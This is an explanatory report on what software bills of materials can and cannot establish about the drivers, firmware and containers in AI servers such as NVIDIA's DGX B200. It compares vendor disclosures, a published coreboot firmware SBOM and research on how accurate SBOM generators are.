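# Software bills of materials for AI infrastructure: what they can and cannot prove about drivers and firmware

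## What is a software bill of materials, and what software does an AI server run?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on each other. A component is a separately identifiable unit of software, such as a library (ready-made code that other programs call) or a firmware image. The idea comes from manufacturing. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces it from the itemised engineering drawings of First World War weapons makers to the IBM database that tracked the parts of the Apollo spacecraft.

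Software companies took up the practice because they too build largely from other people's parts. A program uses libraries, those libraries use others, and the customer usually sees none of them. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging library. According to Zhang and colleagues, the library was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Organisations with SBOMs for their products could search them for the library's name, while others had to ask their suppliers or check by hand.

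The closest thing to an agreed definition comes from CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, issued this guidance in July 2026 with 17 partner organisations, including the NSA and the German and French cybersecurity agencies. It creates no new legal duty. CISA describes an SBOM as a "nested inventory", which lists a product's components, their subcomponents, and so on at each level. CISA counts firmware as a component, which matters for AI because an AI server contains far more firmware than most of its users suspect.

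### From power-on to a running model

Firmware is software that is stored on or loaded into a device and runs on the device's own processors. The DGX B200 is a server that NVIDIA builds around eight of its Blackwell-generation GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the computing for AI). NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1* lists about two dozen entries for this server, nearly all of them firmware versions. The server has this firmware before anyone installs an operating system.

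The baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server board, starts first and manages the machine even when the operating system is off. It has its own network interface, and NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* describes how administrators use it to manage the server remotely and install new firmware. Someone who controls the BMC may therefore be able to access much of the rest of the machine.

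The boot firmware, which NVIDIA calls the SBIOS, runs on the main processor, sets up memory and devices, and starts the operating system. The BMC and the boot firmware each have a companion "root of trust", a chip that checks firmware before it runs and has firmware of its own. These parts are separate, and their updates take effect in different ways. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Firmware Update Guide*, new BMC firmware takes effect after a reset of the BMC alone, and new boot firmware after a power cycle of the whole chassis. New root-of-trust firmware requires cutting the mains power to every power supply.

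The GPUs start on their own. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a dedicated security processor that starts running code from read-only memory as soon as the GPU receives power and finishes its secure boot before any driver loads.

The GPU also carries a VBIOS, the firmware in its own flash memory that starts the card. Fernandes, in *[PATCH 3/6] nova-core*, a proposed addition to the Linux kernel's documentation, describes the VBIOS of a chip from the older Ampere generation as a chain of four images: a standard PC start-up image, an image that produces graphics output during start-up, and two "secure firmware" images. Code in the last image initialises the hardware before the driver loads and can write to registers that the main processor cannot touch. Fernandes, who works at NVIDIA, writes of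 the secure firmware, "It is not clear why FwSec has 2 different images." If an NVIDIA engineer had to leave that open, a buyer is unlikely to work out the contents of a VBIOS without the maker's help.

Once Linux is running, it loads the kernel driver, the host software through which the operating system controls the GPU. NVIDIA's driver consists of five kernel modules, which the company ships in two versions, one proprietary and one with published source code. Blackwell GPUs work only with the version whose source is published. This makes the driver easier to inspect, but only to a degree.

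Driver-loaded firmware ships with the driver and is copied onto the GPU when the driver starts. Since the Turing generation, NVIDIA's GPUs have included a GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that takes over initialisation and management work from the host. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's explanation that the company split the core of its proprietary driver between the main processor and the GSP. NVIDIA publishes the source of the kernel modules but supplies the GSP portion as compiled binaries, which the Linux distribution Debian files under "non-free-firmware". So "open-source GPU driver" accurately describes the code that runs in the Linux kernel, but not the firmware that runs on the GSP.

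The GSP files sit on the server's ordinary disk, in a folder under /lib/firmware/nvidia/, as NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware* shows. Getting them onto a Hopper or Blackwell GPU takes a short exchange, which the Linux kernel documentation describes for nova, an open-source driver that Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* introduces as the intended successor to the older community driver, nouveau:

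1. The driver waits until the security processor has finished its own boot.
2. The driver sends it one message, with the memory address of a small loader program (the FMC), a hash of that program, a public key and a signature.
3. The security processor verifies the signature and starts the loader.
4. The loader authenticates the main GSP firmware and starts it.

On Ampere chips the driver had to pull code out of the VBIOS and steer several separate stages to reach the same result.

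Some network cards in an AI server are computers themselves. NVIDIA's *DGX GBx00_Bx00_SPOD_NMC 2.3.1* (2026), a table of software versions for the DGX family, lists firmware for the B200's ConnectX-7 network cards and a software bundle for its BlueField-3. The BlueField is a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system. It can also have its own BMC, and NVIDIA's *Appendix* on the earlier BlueField-2 gives a separate procedure for updating one. A full inventory of the server therefore has to cover the DPU's operating system and firmware, as well as the firmware of any BMC on it.

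The layer above the driver is a platform for running general computation on GPUs, such as NVIDIA's CUDA or AMD's ROCm. NVIDIA ships the basic CUDA library, libcuda, with the driver and installs it among the system's ordinary libraries. NVIDIA warns that all parts of the driver stack, including libcuda, must match in version within a release. Most AI programs run in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. NVIDIA publishes its AI frameworks, libraries and development kits as containers, and treats drivers and cluster management as a separate category, "infrastructure software".

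When a container starts, the container toolkit gives it access to the GPU and makes the host's driver libraries, including libcuda, visible inside it. An SBOM generated from the container image can therefore be correct and still omit libcuda, the library through which every GPU call passes, because it is not in the image. Inside the container, a framework such as PyTorch loads the model's weights and runs the model.

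| Layer | Who usually writes it | Where it is stored | Is the source public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | Server maker, often on a base from the firmware company AMI or the OpenBMC project | Flash memory on the server board | Sometimes the base, seldom the finished image |
| Boot firmware | Server maker with a specialist firmware company | Flash memory on the server board | Seldom, though a common base (EDK II) is open |
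| VBIOS | GPU maker | Flash memory on the GPU card | No |
| Driver-loaded firmware | GPU maker | Server's disk, then copied to the GPU | No |
| Kernel driver | GPU maker | Server's disk | Yes for AMD and for NVIDIA's open modules |
| Network-card and DPU firmware | Card maker | On the card | Mostly not, apart from the DPU's Linux parts |
| CUDA or ROCm libraries | NVIDIA or AMD | Server's disk and container images | CUDA mostly not, ROCm mostly yes |
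| Container toolkit | GPU maker | Server's disk | Yes |
| Frameworks | Open-source projects, with vendors' own builds | Container images | Yes |

The table leaves out smaller devices that also have firmware. In the DGX B200, these include PCIe switches from Broadcom, signal retimers from Astera Labs, network adapters from Intel, drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, and power supplies from Delta and LiteOn. NVIDIA sells the machine as one product but did not write all its software, and it presumably depends on its suppliers for the component lists of some of these parts.

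The closer software is to the hardware, the less likely its source code is to be published. A buyer can use a framework's source code to list its components independently and compare the result with the vendor's list. For a VBIOS, the buyer must either trust the maker's list or use binary analysis to work out what the compiled file contains without its source code. An SBOM would therefore be most useful for the layers where it is hardest to check.

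### One record, field by field

CISA sets out 17 data fields, of which nine describe the SBOM and eight describe each component in it. Ten are new since the first edition, which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published in 2021. The new fields include the component's hash and the SBOM's signature.

NVIDIA's *Chapter 47. Acknowledgements*, the licence notices for its Linux driver, states that the GSP firmware contains code from Mbed TLS, an open-source library for encryption and secure connections. The record below uses this library to illustrate the fields. It shows what an outside laboratory might write from NVIDIA's public notices alone. The laboratory, its tool and the date are invented.

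| Field | What it records | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| **About the SBOM** | | |
| SBOM Author | Who created the list | Example Laboratory |
| SBOM Author Signature | The author's digital signature | A value made with Example Laboratory's key |
| SBOM Data Format Name | The file format | CycloneDX |
| SBOM Data Format Version | The version of that format | 1.6 |
| SBOM Generation Context | The stage in the software's life, and the data available then | After build |
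| SBOM Timestamp | When the author last changed the list | 2026-12-01T09:00:00Z |
| SBOM Tool Name | The tool that produced it | Example Scanner |
| SBOM Tool Version | The tool's version | 2.4.0 |
| SBOM Version | The edition of this list | 1.0.0 |
| **About the component** | | |
| Component Name | The producer's name for it | Mbed TLS |
| Component Version | The producer's version identifier | Unknown |
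| Component Producer | Who created it | Mbed TLS project |
| Component Identifiers | Keys for looking it up in databases | pkg:github/armmbed/mbedtls |
| Component License | The licence terms | Apache-2.0 |
| Component Dependency Relationship | Which component needs or includes which | GSP firmware of driver 595.80 includes Mbed TLS |
| Component Hash Value | A hash of the executable file | Unknown |
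| Component Hash Algorithm | How the author computed the hash | Unknown |

A full SBOM would repeat the eight component fields for the GSP firmware itself and for everything else inside it.

NVIDIA's notice gives no version for Mbed TLS, so nobody can tell which of the library's past flaws apply, since a flaw typically affects only some versions. NVIDIA built the firmware and could presumably supply the version within minutes. The hash is missing because CISA defines it over an executable file, and Mbed TLS no longer has a file of its own once NVIDIA has compiled it into the firmware. The laboratory could hash the whole GSP file, but that value would belong in the firmware's record, not the library's. CISA asks authors to state whether they do not know a value or are withholding it, so a buyer who finds a gap in a maker's list should at least learn which is the case.

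The author and producer fields differ in this record, which shows that someone other than the software's maker wrote the list. The generation context matters because a list made from source code before the build can differ from one made by analysing the finished binary. The contents also depend on which package the list covers. NVIDIA's notice places Mbed TLS in the proprietary flavour of its main kernel module and does not mention the open flavour, so a single list for "the NVIDIA driver" could be wrong for users of one flavour.

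Under CISA's coverage rule, an inventory should list every component, even indirect dependencies, with a separate entry for each copy that differs from the others. For example, both halves of the DGX B200 use the same model of Astera Labs retimer, a chip that cleans up high-speed signals, but its firmware is version 2.07.19 on the motherboard tray and 2.20.20 on the GPU tray. An inventory with a single entry for "retimer firmware" would misdescribe one of them.

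### SPDX and CycloneDX

The two dominant file formats are SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) and CycloneDX. SPDX began in 2011 as a community effort to describe software packages and their licences, when companies were struggling to track the open-source code in their products. It became an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962, in 2021. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, introduced CycloneDX in 2018. Zhang and colleagues describe its purpose as assessing the vulnerabilities that a product inherits from its components. The standards body Ecma International adopted it as ECMA-424 in 2024.

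The difference between SPDX and CycloneDX is small for a buyer of AI servers. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format that their tools can process, and it names these two. Both have added fields for AI models and datasets, but those fields don't describe the firmware beneath the model. A valid file can also be incomplete, since a CycloneDX document passes the format check even if it omits a component such as Mbed TLS.

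### Hash, signature, CVE and VEX

A **hash** is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any bit of the file changes. A buyer can compute the hash of the GSP file on a server's disk and compare it with the value in an SBOM. A match means the file on disk is identical to the one the SBOM describes, but it doesn't show whether that original file was sound.

A **digital signature** is a value showing that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. The GPU's security processor checks a signature before it starts the firmware loader, and CISA wants SBOMs to be signed too. Because a signature identifies the key, how far it can be trusted depends on how well the owner protects that key.

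A **CVE** is the public identifier of a known software vulnerability. For example, CIRCL's *CVE-2024-0150 (GCVE-0-2024-0150)* (2025) describes a flaw in NVIDIA's GPU display driver that lets data be written outside the memory set aside for it, and lists R535, R550, R560 and R565 as affected release branches. Someone who knows a server's driver version can check it against that list.

**VEX** (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) is a machine-readable statement of whether a known vulnerability affects a given product. If researchers found a flaw in a part of Mbed TLS that the GSP firmware never uses, NVIDIA could issue a VEX statement that the firmware is not affected. Its customers could then skip an unnecessary update, but they would be trusting NVIDIA's claim.

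### Five claims that are easy to confuse

A supplier that offers an SBOM as assurance could be making at least five different claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

1. **The list is authentic.** It comes from the author it names and nobody has altered it since. A valid signature supports this claim, so long as the author's key is safe.

2. **The list is complete.** Every component in the software appears in it. A signature does not help here, because NVIDIA could sign, in good faith, a list that lacks Mbed TLS. CISA hopes that a recipient who does not find a vulnerable component in an SBOM can conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them, an inference that collapses if the list has holes. Yet CISA puts checks of accuracy and completeness outside the scope of its minimum elements, and suggests binary analysis or open-source repositories for the purpose.

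3. **The machine runs what the SBOM lists.** An SBOM describes a release, and a particular server may have an older VBIOS or a tampered one. Settings matter as well: the Linux kernel documentation describes "knobs" on NVIDIA GPUs, among them the confidential computing mode, that an operator can change without any firmware update. Evidence on this has to come from the machine itself, for instance through attestation, a device's signed report of the firmware and settings it is running.

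4. **The listed software has no known vulnerability.** This one has a date on it. A new CVE can make it false overnight without a change to the list or the software.

5. **The software does nothing hidden.** Names, versions and licences describe where code came from, and behaviour is a separate matter. If someone at a supplier planted a backdoor in the firmware before release, the supplier would compute the hash over the backdoored file, sign the list and ship both. Every check of the file against the SBOM would then pass.

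## Which parts of the AI stack do vendors list today?

NVIDIA's customers can download SBOMs for its enterprise containers, which are at the top of the stack, as JSON files from the NGC Catalog, the company's online library of AI software. NVIDIA says it also has SBOMs for the layer that includes its drivers, but a web search does not find a driver SBOM. The company's public description of the SBOMs for that layer does not mention GPU firmware.

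### Containers

Containers are the easiest part of the stack to list because they consist largely of open-source packages, and the package manager records the name and version of each one it installs. NVIDIA reviews the SBOMs for the containers in AI Enterprise, its paid suite of AI software, as part of the release process. It also signs every container image in its catalogue, and customers can verify the signatures with NVIDIA's public key and open-source tools.

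CISA's minimum elements call for a signature on the SBOM file, but NVIDIA describes a signature only on the image. The label "JSON" also doesn't show whether the file is SPDX or CycloneDX, because JSON is a general way of writing structured data that both can use. A buyer has to open the file to see which fields it has.

An SBOM that a buyer files with the purchase documents may also be out of date within weeks. NVIDIA maintains each production release of its application software for nine months and issues security updates every month, and an update can change the components in the image.

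For libcuda, which comes from the host, the buyer needs the driver's list instead.

### The driver

Besides the application software in these containers, AI Enterprise has an infrastructure layer, which consists of the drivers and the operators that install and manage GPU and network software across a cluster. According to NVIDIA, "both layers include a comprehensive Software Bill of Materials". When NVIDIA cannot fix a vulnerability immediately, it adds VEX documents.

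Read literally, this promises an SBOM for the driver, but it is less clear which form of the driver the SBOM covers. A server can receive the driver as a container image or through an ordinary installer, and NVIDIA mentions signed container images in the same sentence as the SBOMs. NVIDIA's *Securing the AI Software Stack* describes the company's methods for securing application containers and says many of them also apply to infrastructure software delivered as containers. It also notes that parts of the infrastructure layer are proprietary binaries. A customer who uses the installer should therefore ask whether the SBOM covers that package too.

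The firmware files in the driver package raise a similar problem. An SBOM for the driver might give the GSP firmware a single entry, list the libraries inside it, or omit it. NVIDIA's statement is consistent with all three, so a buyer would need to see the SBOM to know which is true.

A web search found no SBOM files for NVIDIA's Linux driver or its CUDA Toolkit, the kit for writing CUDA programs. This does not prove that NVIDIA publishes none, because it may give them to subscribers through the catalogue or on request. A buyer with a subscription should check both before concluding that none exist.

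### The "government ready" driver

NVIDIA's *Currently Designated "Government Ready" Software* lists the Data Center GPU Driver alongside PyTorch, the Triton inference server and the GPU Operator. A buyer might expect software with this label to have the fullest documentation.

NVIDIA's *Government Ready Containers*, however, defines the label without mentioning an SBOM. The software must meet the security requirements for use under FedRAMP High (the strictest level of the US government's approval programme for cloud services) or an equivalent. NVIDIA builds the containers on a version of Ubuntu Linux that follows the US Defense Department's secure-configuration guides, and includes versions of common encryption libraries that support the federal cryptography standard.

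The driver container has its own catalogue page, which NVIDIA last updated on 17 July 2026. The public part of the page directs customers to a tab with security scan results and to VEX documents for certain open-source vulnerabilities. It does not mention an SBOM, and the container is available only to subscribers. Some kind of component inventory must still exist, because a scanner has to identify the packages in an image before it can match them with known flaws.

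This container's contents are also not final when NVIDIA releases it. In its installation guide, NVIDIA tells customers on Ubuntu 24.04 to supply an access token, which the container uses to download kernel headers and "other necessary packages" from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu. Kernel headers are the files a compiler needs to build a module for a particular Linux kernel. NVIDIA cannot list at release the exact package versions that a customer's server will download later. For a complete inventory, the customer would have to scan the container after it has started.

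The label also leaves gaps around the driver. NVIDIA has no government-ready versions yet of the following:

- the driver for GPUDirect Storage, which moves data straight between storage and GPU memory
- the driver for GDRCopy, which lets the main processor copy data to and from GPU memory
- the Confidential Computing Manager, which controls the GPUs' confidential computing mode

The GPU Operator also depends on Node Feature Discovery, an open-source program that detects the hardware in each server. NVIDIA does not maintain a government-ready version of it and recommends the project's own release. A buyer who needs any of these components has to collect separate evidence for it.

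### The acknowledgements as a partial list

The best public substitute for a driver SBOM is NVIDIA's *Acknowledgements*, the chapter of licence notices that the Mbed TLS example came from. It lists more than thirty pieces of third-party code in or around Linux driver 595.80. The table compares it with CISA's eight component fields.

| SBOM field | What the acknowledgements give |
|---|---|
| Component Name | Given for every entry |
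| Component Version | Almost never; SoftFloat, a library that emulates floating-point arithmetic in software, is an exception ("Release 3d") |
| Component Producer | Usually clear from the copyright line |
| Component Identifiers | Often a web address, but no key for a vulnerability database |
| Component License | Usually the full text |
| Component Dependency Relationship | Sometimes the exact file, sometimes only "the driver" |
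| Component Hash Value | Missing |
| Component Hash Algorithm | Missing |

The lack of version numbers is the most serious gap. The copyright notice for zlib, a compression library, ends in 2017, and the one for libcurl, a network transfer library, ends in 2023. These dates are a clue to the versions but cannot replace version numbers, because an engineer can update the code without updating the notice.

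Some entries give more useful dependency information than others. NVIDIA states that zlib is in libcudadebugger.so, part of its debugger for CUDA programs. If zlib had a flaw, an operator could check whether its servers have that file and whether anything uses it. For musl, an implementation of the standard C library, NVIDIA writes only that the Linux driver uses code from it. A flaw in musl could therefore affect almost any part of the driver, and an outsider would have to search the binaries to find the affected code.

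Several of the named libraries matter for security, including OpenSSL, which handles encryption, and libspdm, which implements a protocol that devices use to prove their identity and report their measurements. An attacker who found an exploitable flaw in libspdm might be able to interfere with the attestation a buyer relies on. NVIDIA gives no version for OpenSSL or libspdm, as with Mbed TLS.

NVIDIA wrote the chapter to comply with other people's licences, so it has no reason to acknowledge its own code there. An SBOM would also need to list libcuda, the kernel modules and the GSP firmware. The chapter is therefore good evidence that the driver package contains the components it lists, but very little evidence that the package lacks others. Buyers can use the chapter to check any SBOM that NVIDIA supplies for the same driver release. Every component the chapter acknowledges as part of the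 software should appear in the SBOM, and NVIDIA should be able to explain any that does not.

### Driver lists that customers may not receive

Starting in March 2027, Microsoft will require companies that submit drivers for recent versions of Windows 11 or for Windows Server 2025 to include an SBOM in SPDX 3.0 format for each driver, and a VEX statement where one applies. Microsoft will not sign drivers submitted without them. It announced the rule on its hardware certification blog, and a forum reposted the announcement as *Windows 11 driver signing will require SBOMs and VEX statements starting March 2027*.

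The SBOM must contain much more than the acknowledgements do. It must list the maker's own components as well as third-party ones, include indirect dependencies, and give accurate versions and package identifiers. Microsoft's wording covers "all firmware and software components". If Microsoft applies this wording strictly, firmware files inside a driver package will need entries too.

However, Microsoft will not distribute the SBOMs to end users with the driver. It has also delayed enforcement of the rule. Its *Windows Hardware Compatibility Requirements* for Windows 11 version 25H2 gave the second half of 2026 as the planned start.

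The rule does not apply to Linux, which most AI servers run, but it could still help buyers who want SBOMs for Linux drivers. A GPU maker that wants Microsoft to sign its Windows driver will need a process for listing the driver's components, and the Linux driver probably shares much of the same code. After March 2027, the company will find it hard to argue that it is technically unable to produce an SBOM for its Linux driver. It could still refuse to share one for commercial reasons.

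### A published SBOM for server firmware

By contrast, at least one boot firmware supplier publishes an SBOM that anyone can download. 3mdeb (2026) released it for its Dasharo firmware on the ASRock TURIND8UD, a server board for AMD processors. Dasharo builds on coreboot, an open-source boot firmware project.

The method, which the project explains in coreboot's *Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, runs as part of the firmware build:

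1. The developer selects which components the SBOM should cover.
2. For each component, the developer points the build to a file that describes it. If the developer does not, coreboot uses a generic description with a name and perhaps a version.
3. For some components, the build can generate basic data. It reads the commit hash, which identifies an exact state of the source code, from an open-source project's repository, or it analyses a closed binary.
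4. A tool called goswid combines the descriptions into one file. Each description becomes a CoSWID tag, a compact record of a single piece of software.
5. The build stores the combined file inside the firmware image.

Because the list is stored inside the firmware image, someone who reads the firmware from a board's flash memory can also extract the list. The list file begins with a recognisable marker, so a tool can find it without parsing the rest of the image. Storing the list in the image makes it easier to match to a machine, but someone who can alter the firmware can presumably alter the list too.

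The project's developers advise against using the generic descriptions in step 2, which they say contain very little information or "even worse wrong information". An automated build can therefore produce an incorrect SBOM if nobody replaces these defaults.

The 3mdeb file is in CycloneDX 1.4 format, dates from 21 July 2026 and has 86 entries. They fall into these groups:

| Entries | Number | Form of version | CPE identifier? |
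|---|---|---|---|
| coreboot | 1 | Commit hash | Yes, without a version |
| LinuxBoot, a Linux kernel and runtime used as firmware | 1 | 6.19 | No |
| AMD openSIL, open-source code that initialises the processor | 1 | Commit hash | Yes, without a version |
| AMD microcode, updates to the processor's internal instructions | 6 | Revision and date | Yes |
| AMD "PMU" code and data | 30 | Four-part number | No |
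| Other files for AMD's security processor, including keys | 46 | Mostly four-part numbers | No |
| GCC, the compiler | 1 | 14.2.0 | Yes |

A CPE is a standard product name that vulnerability databases use to link a CVE to the software it affects. Only nine entries have one. The CPEs for coreboot and openSIL do not specify a version, so a search on them could return flaws from any release. Those for the microcode combine a revision number and a date in the version field, which may not match the format a database uses. GCC has the entry best suited to an automatic search, but it was used to build the firmware and does not run on the board.

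Every entry also has a package URL, an identifier that normally names the registry or code host a package comes from, such as GitHub. All 86 package URLs in this file are of the "generic" type, which does not point to any registry. They distinguish the entries within the file, but a scanner will find a match only if its database uses the same strings.

Of the 86 entries, 82 are AMD binaries and keys, and 72 share the description "AMD Platform Security Processor Firmware". This processor, a separate core inside AMD's chips, has its own bootloader and operating system. The SBOM gives a version for each of them but does not list the libraries inside. LinuxBoot is open source, but the SBOM also leaves out its contents, listing an entire Linux kernel and the programs packed with it on one line.

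The dependency data is just as flat, listing 84 components that coreboot depends on but none of their own dependencies, which CISA's "nested inventory" would include. The file also has no component hashes, so a buyer who extracted AMD's bootloader from the image could compare its version number with the SBOM but could not use the SBOM to confirm that the file was unaltered.

For AMD's closed parts, 3mdeb publishes a name and a version for each file, about as much as NVIDIA gives in its firmware table for the DGX B200. 3mdeb's SBOM is easier for software to process and covers many more small pieces, but it can't include what AMD hasn't disclosed. The coreboot developers accept this limit and ask the makers of closed binaries to generate an SBOM during their own builds and supply it with the file. They note that no component currently comes with one.

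The list also has no entry for the BMC. This follows coreboot's general approach that a device that can run on its own, such as a BMC, should have its own SBOM. Otherwise, a BMC update would make the boot firmware's list wrong. The buyer of such a board therefore needs at least two SBOMs for the board alone, not counting any GPUs or network cards.

### What happened when the US Air Force asked

A large customer can ask suppliers directly for SBOMs. Bauer and Wright (2023), in *USAF C-SCRM/SBOM*, describe how a US Air Force software group began to do this. The group was assembling a test system that imitated the hardware and software of a Space Force weapon system. It planned to collect SBOMs for the firmware, operating system and mission software from well-known suppliers, which the slides don't name. It was also trying out tools that generate SBOMs or search them for vulnerabilities.

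The obstacles were mostly organisational. Because nothing required SBOMs, few suppliers felt compelled to create them or request them from their own suppliers. Some might treat their software as proprietary and restrict access to SBOMs from the actual build. The Defense Department had not settled where to store the files or who should collect and check them. A vulnerability in an unclassified system also often becomes classified information, which limits who can work on it.

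The same group had earlier taken part in a project to assess four large hardware suppliers (Cisco, HPE, Dell and Oracle) through technical visits to their sites. Bauer and Wright report that such visits revealed a third company manufacturing significant internet hardware for a top-tier supplier, which a commercial supply-chain search had not been able to find. An SBOM might not have revealed it either, because CISA's fields record who created the software, not who assembled the equipment.

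These slides concern weapon systems, and AI servers may differ. Two years later, the same speakers covered a closer case, high-performance computing, in the talk *US Air Force Experience Collecting SBOMs for High Performance Computing* (Bauer and Wright, 2025). Their abstract describes generating SBOMs for firmware, embedded software and open-source software to see further down the supply chain. It mentions "pain points" with firmware and software, differences between industries, problems of scale, and the question of how often to generate a new list. It names no suppliers and gives no completion rates, so it supports only the conclusion that a customer with unusual buying power still found firmware SBOMs difficult.

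### Layer by layer

In the table, "not found" means that a web search did not turn up an SBOM, though one may be available behind a login or on request. "Not examined" means that we did not check whether the supplier publishes SBOMs. This applies to AMD, Intel, the large server makers, the suppliers of BMC firmware, and NVIDIA's firmware for network cards and DPUs. A buyer should ask each supplier directly.

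| Layer | Published list | Format | Visible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC firmware | Not examined | Unknown | 3mdeb's SBOM for the ASRock board leaves the BMC out |
| Boot firmware | 3mdeb's SBOM for one ASRock board; large server makers not examined | CycloneDX 1.4 | No file hashes, and no contents for AMD's closed files |
| VBIOS | NVIDIA's SBOM statement does not mention it | None | No public component list to compare with the image |
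| Driver-loaded firmware | Mbed TLS, named in NVIDIA's acknowledgements | Text | No version or hash |
| Kernel driver (installer) | NVIDIA's acknowledgements; SBOM not found | Text | Versions mostly missing, and NVIDIA's own components not listed |
| "Government ready" driver container | Scan results and VEX for subscribers; public page does not mention an SBOM | VEX | Some packages arrive only at deployment |
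| Network-card and DPU firmware | Not examined | Unknown | Unknown |
| CUDA Toolkit | SBOM not found | None | No public file to compare with an installation |
| AMD's ROCm | Not examined | Unknown | Unknown |
| NVIDIA's enterprise containers | SBOM for each container in the NGC Catalog | JSON | libcuda comes from the host |

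## How accurate is an SBOM when it arrives?

The accuracy of an SBOM depends first on when it was made, because a generator (a program that writes SBOMs) has different information at each stage. CISA's generation context field records the stage as, for example, "before build", "build" or "after build". The build is the process that turns source code into the files a customer receives.

An SBOM generator that runs before the build reads the source folder. It usually relies mainly on the manifest, where developers declare the packages their project needs, and the lockfile, where a package manager records the exact version of every package it chose, including indirect dependencies. These files give clear names and versions, but they do not cover code that entered the project another way or libraries that the build machine supplies.

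During the build, a tool can record what the compiler reads and produces. Only the maker has the source code, the settings and the finished file in one place. But if the log records only that the compiler read a file called aes.c, a reader cannot tell from it that the file came from Mbed TLS. Someone has to add that fact, as coreboot's developers do with their description files.

After the build, anyone with a copy of the software can list its components. A container normally holds its package manager's database, from which a generator can read names and versions. A firmware image often has no such database, so the tool has to infer the contents from the compiled code and the text left inside it.

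| When | What the generator reads | What it records well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the build | Source code, manifests, lockfiles | Names and versions of declared packages | Copied code, and libraries from the build machine |
| During the build | Source code, build settings, compiler activity | What went into this particular release | The origin of copied code, and the contents of suppliers' closed files |
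| After the build | The finished file or container | What the customer received, including late additions | Names and versions that the build removed |

A buyer often cannot tell from an SBOM which stage of the software lifecycle it describes. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Prado, Boinot and colleagues tested three widely used generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, and only cdxgen filled in the generation context, which records that stage.

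### How a copied library drops off the list

Suppose a firmware team writes in C and needs two outside libraries, zlib for compression and Mbed TLS for encryption. Each step in this example is ordinary practice.

1. The team declares zlib in its manifest, and a package manager downloads it.
2. An engineer copies the source files of Mbed TLS into the project's own folder, perhaps to trim them for a device with little memory. The manifest does not change.
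3. A generator reads the manifest and lists zlib alone.
4. The compiler translates all the source files, the team's own and the copied ones, into machine code.
5. The linker joins the machine code into one executable file. This is static linking, which makes the library's code part of the program.
6. The build removes the function names, which the device does not need, and packs the executable into a firmware image.
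7. The maker ships the image with the list from step 3.

If researchers later find a flaw in Mbed TLS, a customer who searches the SBOM will find nothing and may wrongly conclude that the firmware is unaffected.

Static linking leaves less evidence of a library than dynamic linking does. A dynamically linked program loads the library from a separate file and keeps that file's name in its own header, but statically linked C and C++ libraries leave no such marker (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *RelicBOM*). Listing components from package files also works mainly for other languages, because C and C++ lack an official or universal package manager, according to *Drop the Golden Apples* (2025).

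Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026), in *Poking Around in the Dark*, tested whether generators catch such cases. They wrote a small package that prints its own name and version, so they always knew the right answer, and included it in test programs in different ways. They built 45 tests in six languages, including C, and ran five generators on them: cdxgen, Syft, Trivy, ORT and the Microsoft SBOM Tool.

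The generators passed most of the tests in which a package manager had installed the package. In every language tested, they all missed the package when the researchers had copied its source file into the project. They also all missed the library statically linked into the C program. The researchers deleted the compiled files before each run, so these results mainly concern SBOMs made before the build.

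Prado and colleagues describe a partial workaround in which cdxgen searches a project for filenames that contain a name and a version, such as "jquery-3.2.1", and marks what it finds with its lowest confidence score. This can catch a copied library if the developer kept the original filename. It would miss a file called aes.c, which has no version in its name, and it once produced a component called "for" with the version "license".

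Definitions also differ on whether copied code counts as a component. Reichmann and colleagues quote one from Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, that requires a component to be "a single executable file or an archive file". Read literally, this excludes the copy of Mbed TLS, which no longer has its own file after step 5, so a maker could omit it and still call its list complete. They propose a risk-based definition instead, which covers any externally sourced part that could introduce a vulnerability because it ships as executable code or runs with the product. A buyer who wants Mbed TLS listed needs the supplier to use a definition like this one.

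### Precision and recall

Researchers score a generator by comparing its list with a "ground truth", a list of the components established by other means. They usually report **precision**, the share of entries on the generated list that are correct, and **recall**, the share of the true components that the generated list includes.

Precision = correct entries ÷ all entries on the list

Recall = correct entries ÷ all components in the software

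Suppose a firmware image contains 20 components and its SBOM has 16 entries, 12 of which are correct. Precision is 12 ÷ 16, or 75%. Recall is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%.

The four wrong entries waste the customer's time on flaws in code that the firmware does not contain. The eight missing components are a greater danger because searching the list will not reveal them. If the SBOM gives the right version for only nine of its 12 correct entries, the customer can reliably check nine of the 20 components (45%) against vulnerability records.

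A buyer cannot calculate an SBOM's recall (the share of the software's actual components that it lists) from the SBOM alone, because that requires an independent inventory of the software. Researchers testing SBOM tools also need such an inventory, and their choice of inventory can affect a tool's score more than the tool's quality does.

### Tool, language and lockfile

Prado and colleagues ran their three generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects, all popular ones on GitHub. They created a fresh lockfile for each project and used the packages in it as the ground truth. Average recall, with all the lockfiles available to the tools, was as follows:

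| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The JavaScript scores are low partly because the ground truth included packages used only for building and testing, which Syft and Trivy often leave out. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. Its recall for that project is 31% if development packages count and 100% if they don't.

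Other gaps were plain errors. Trivy sometimes dropped a development package but kept its dependencies, and cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder called "examples".

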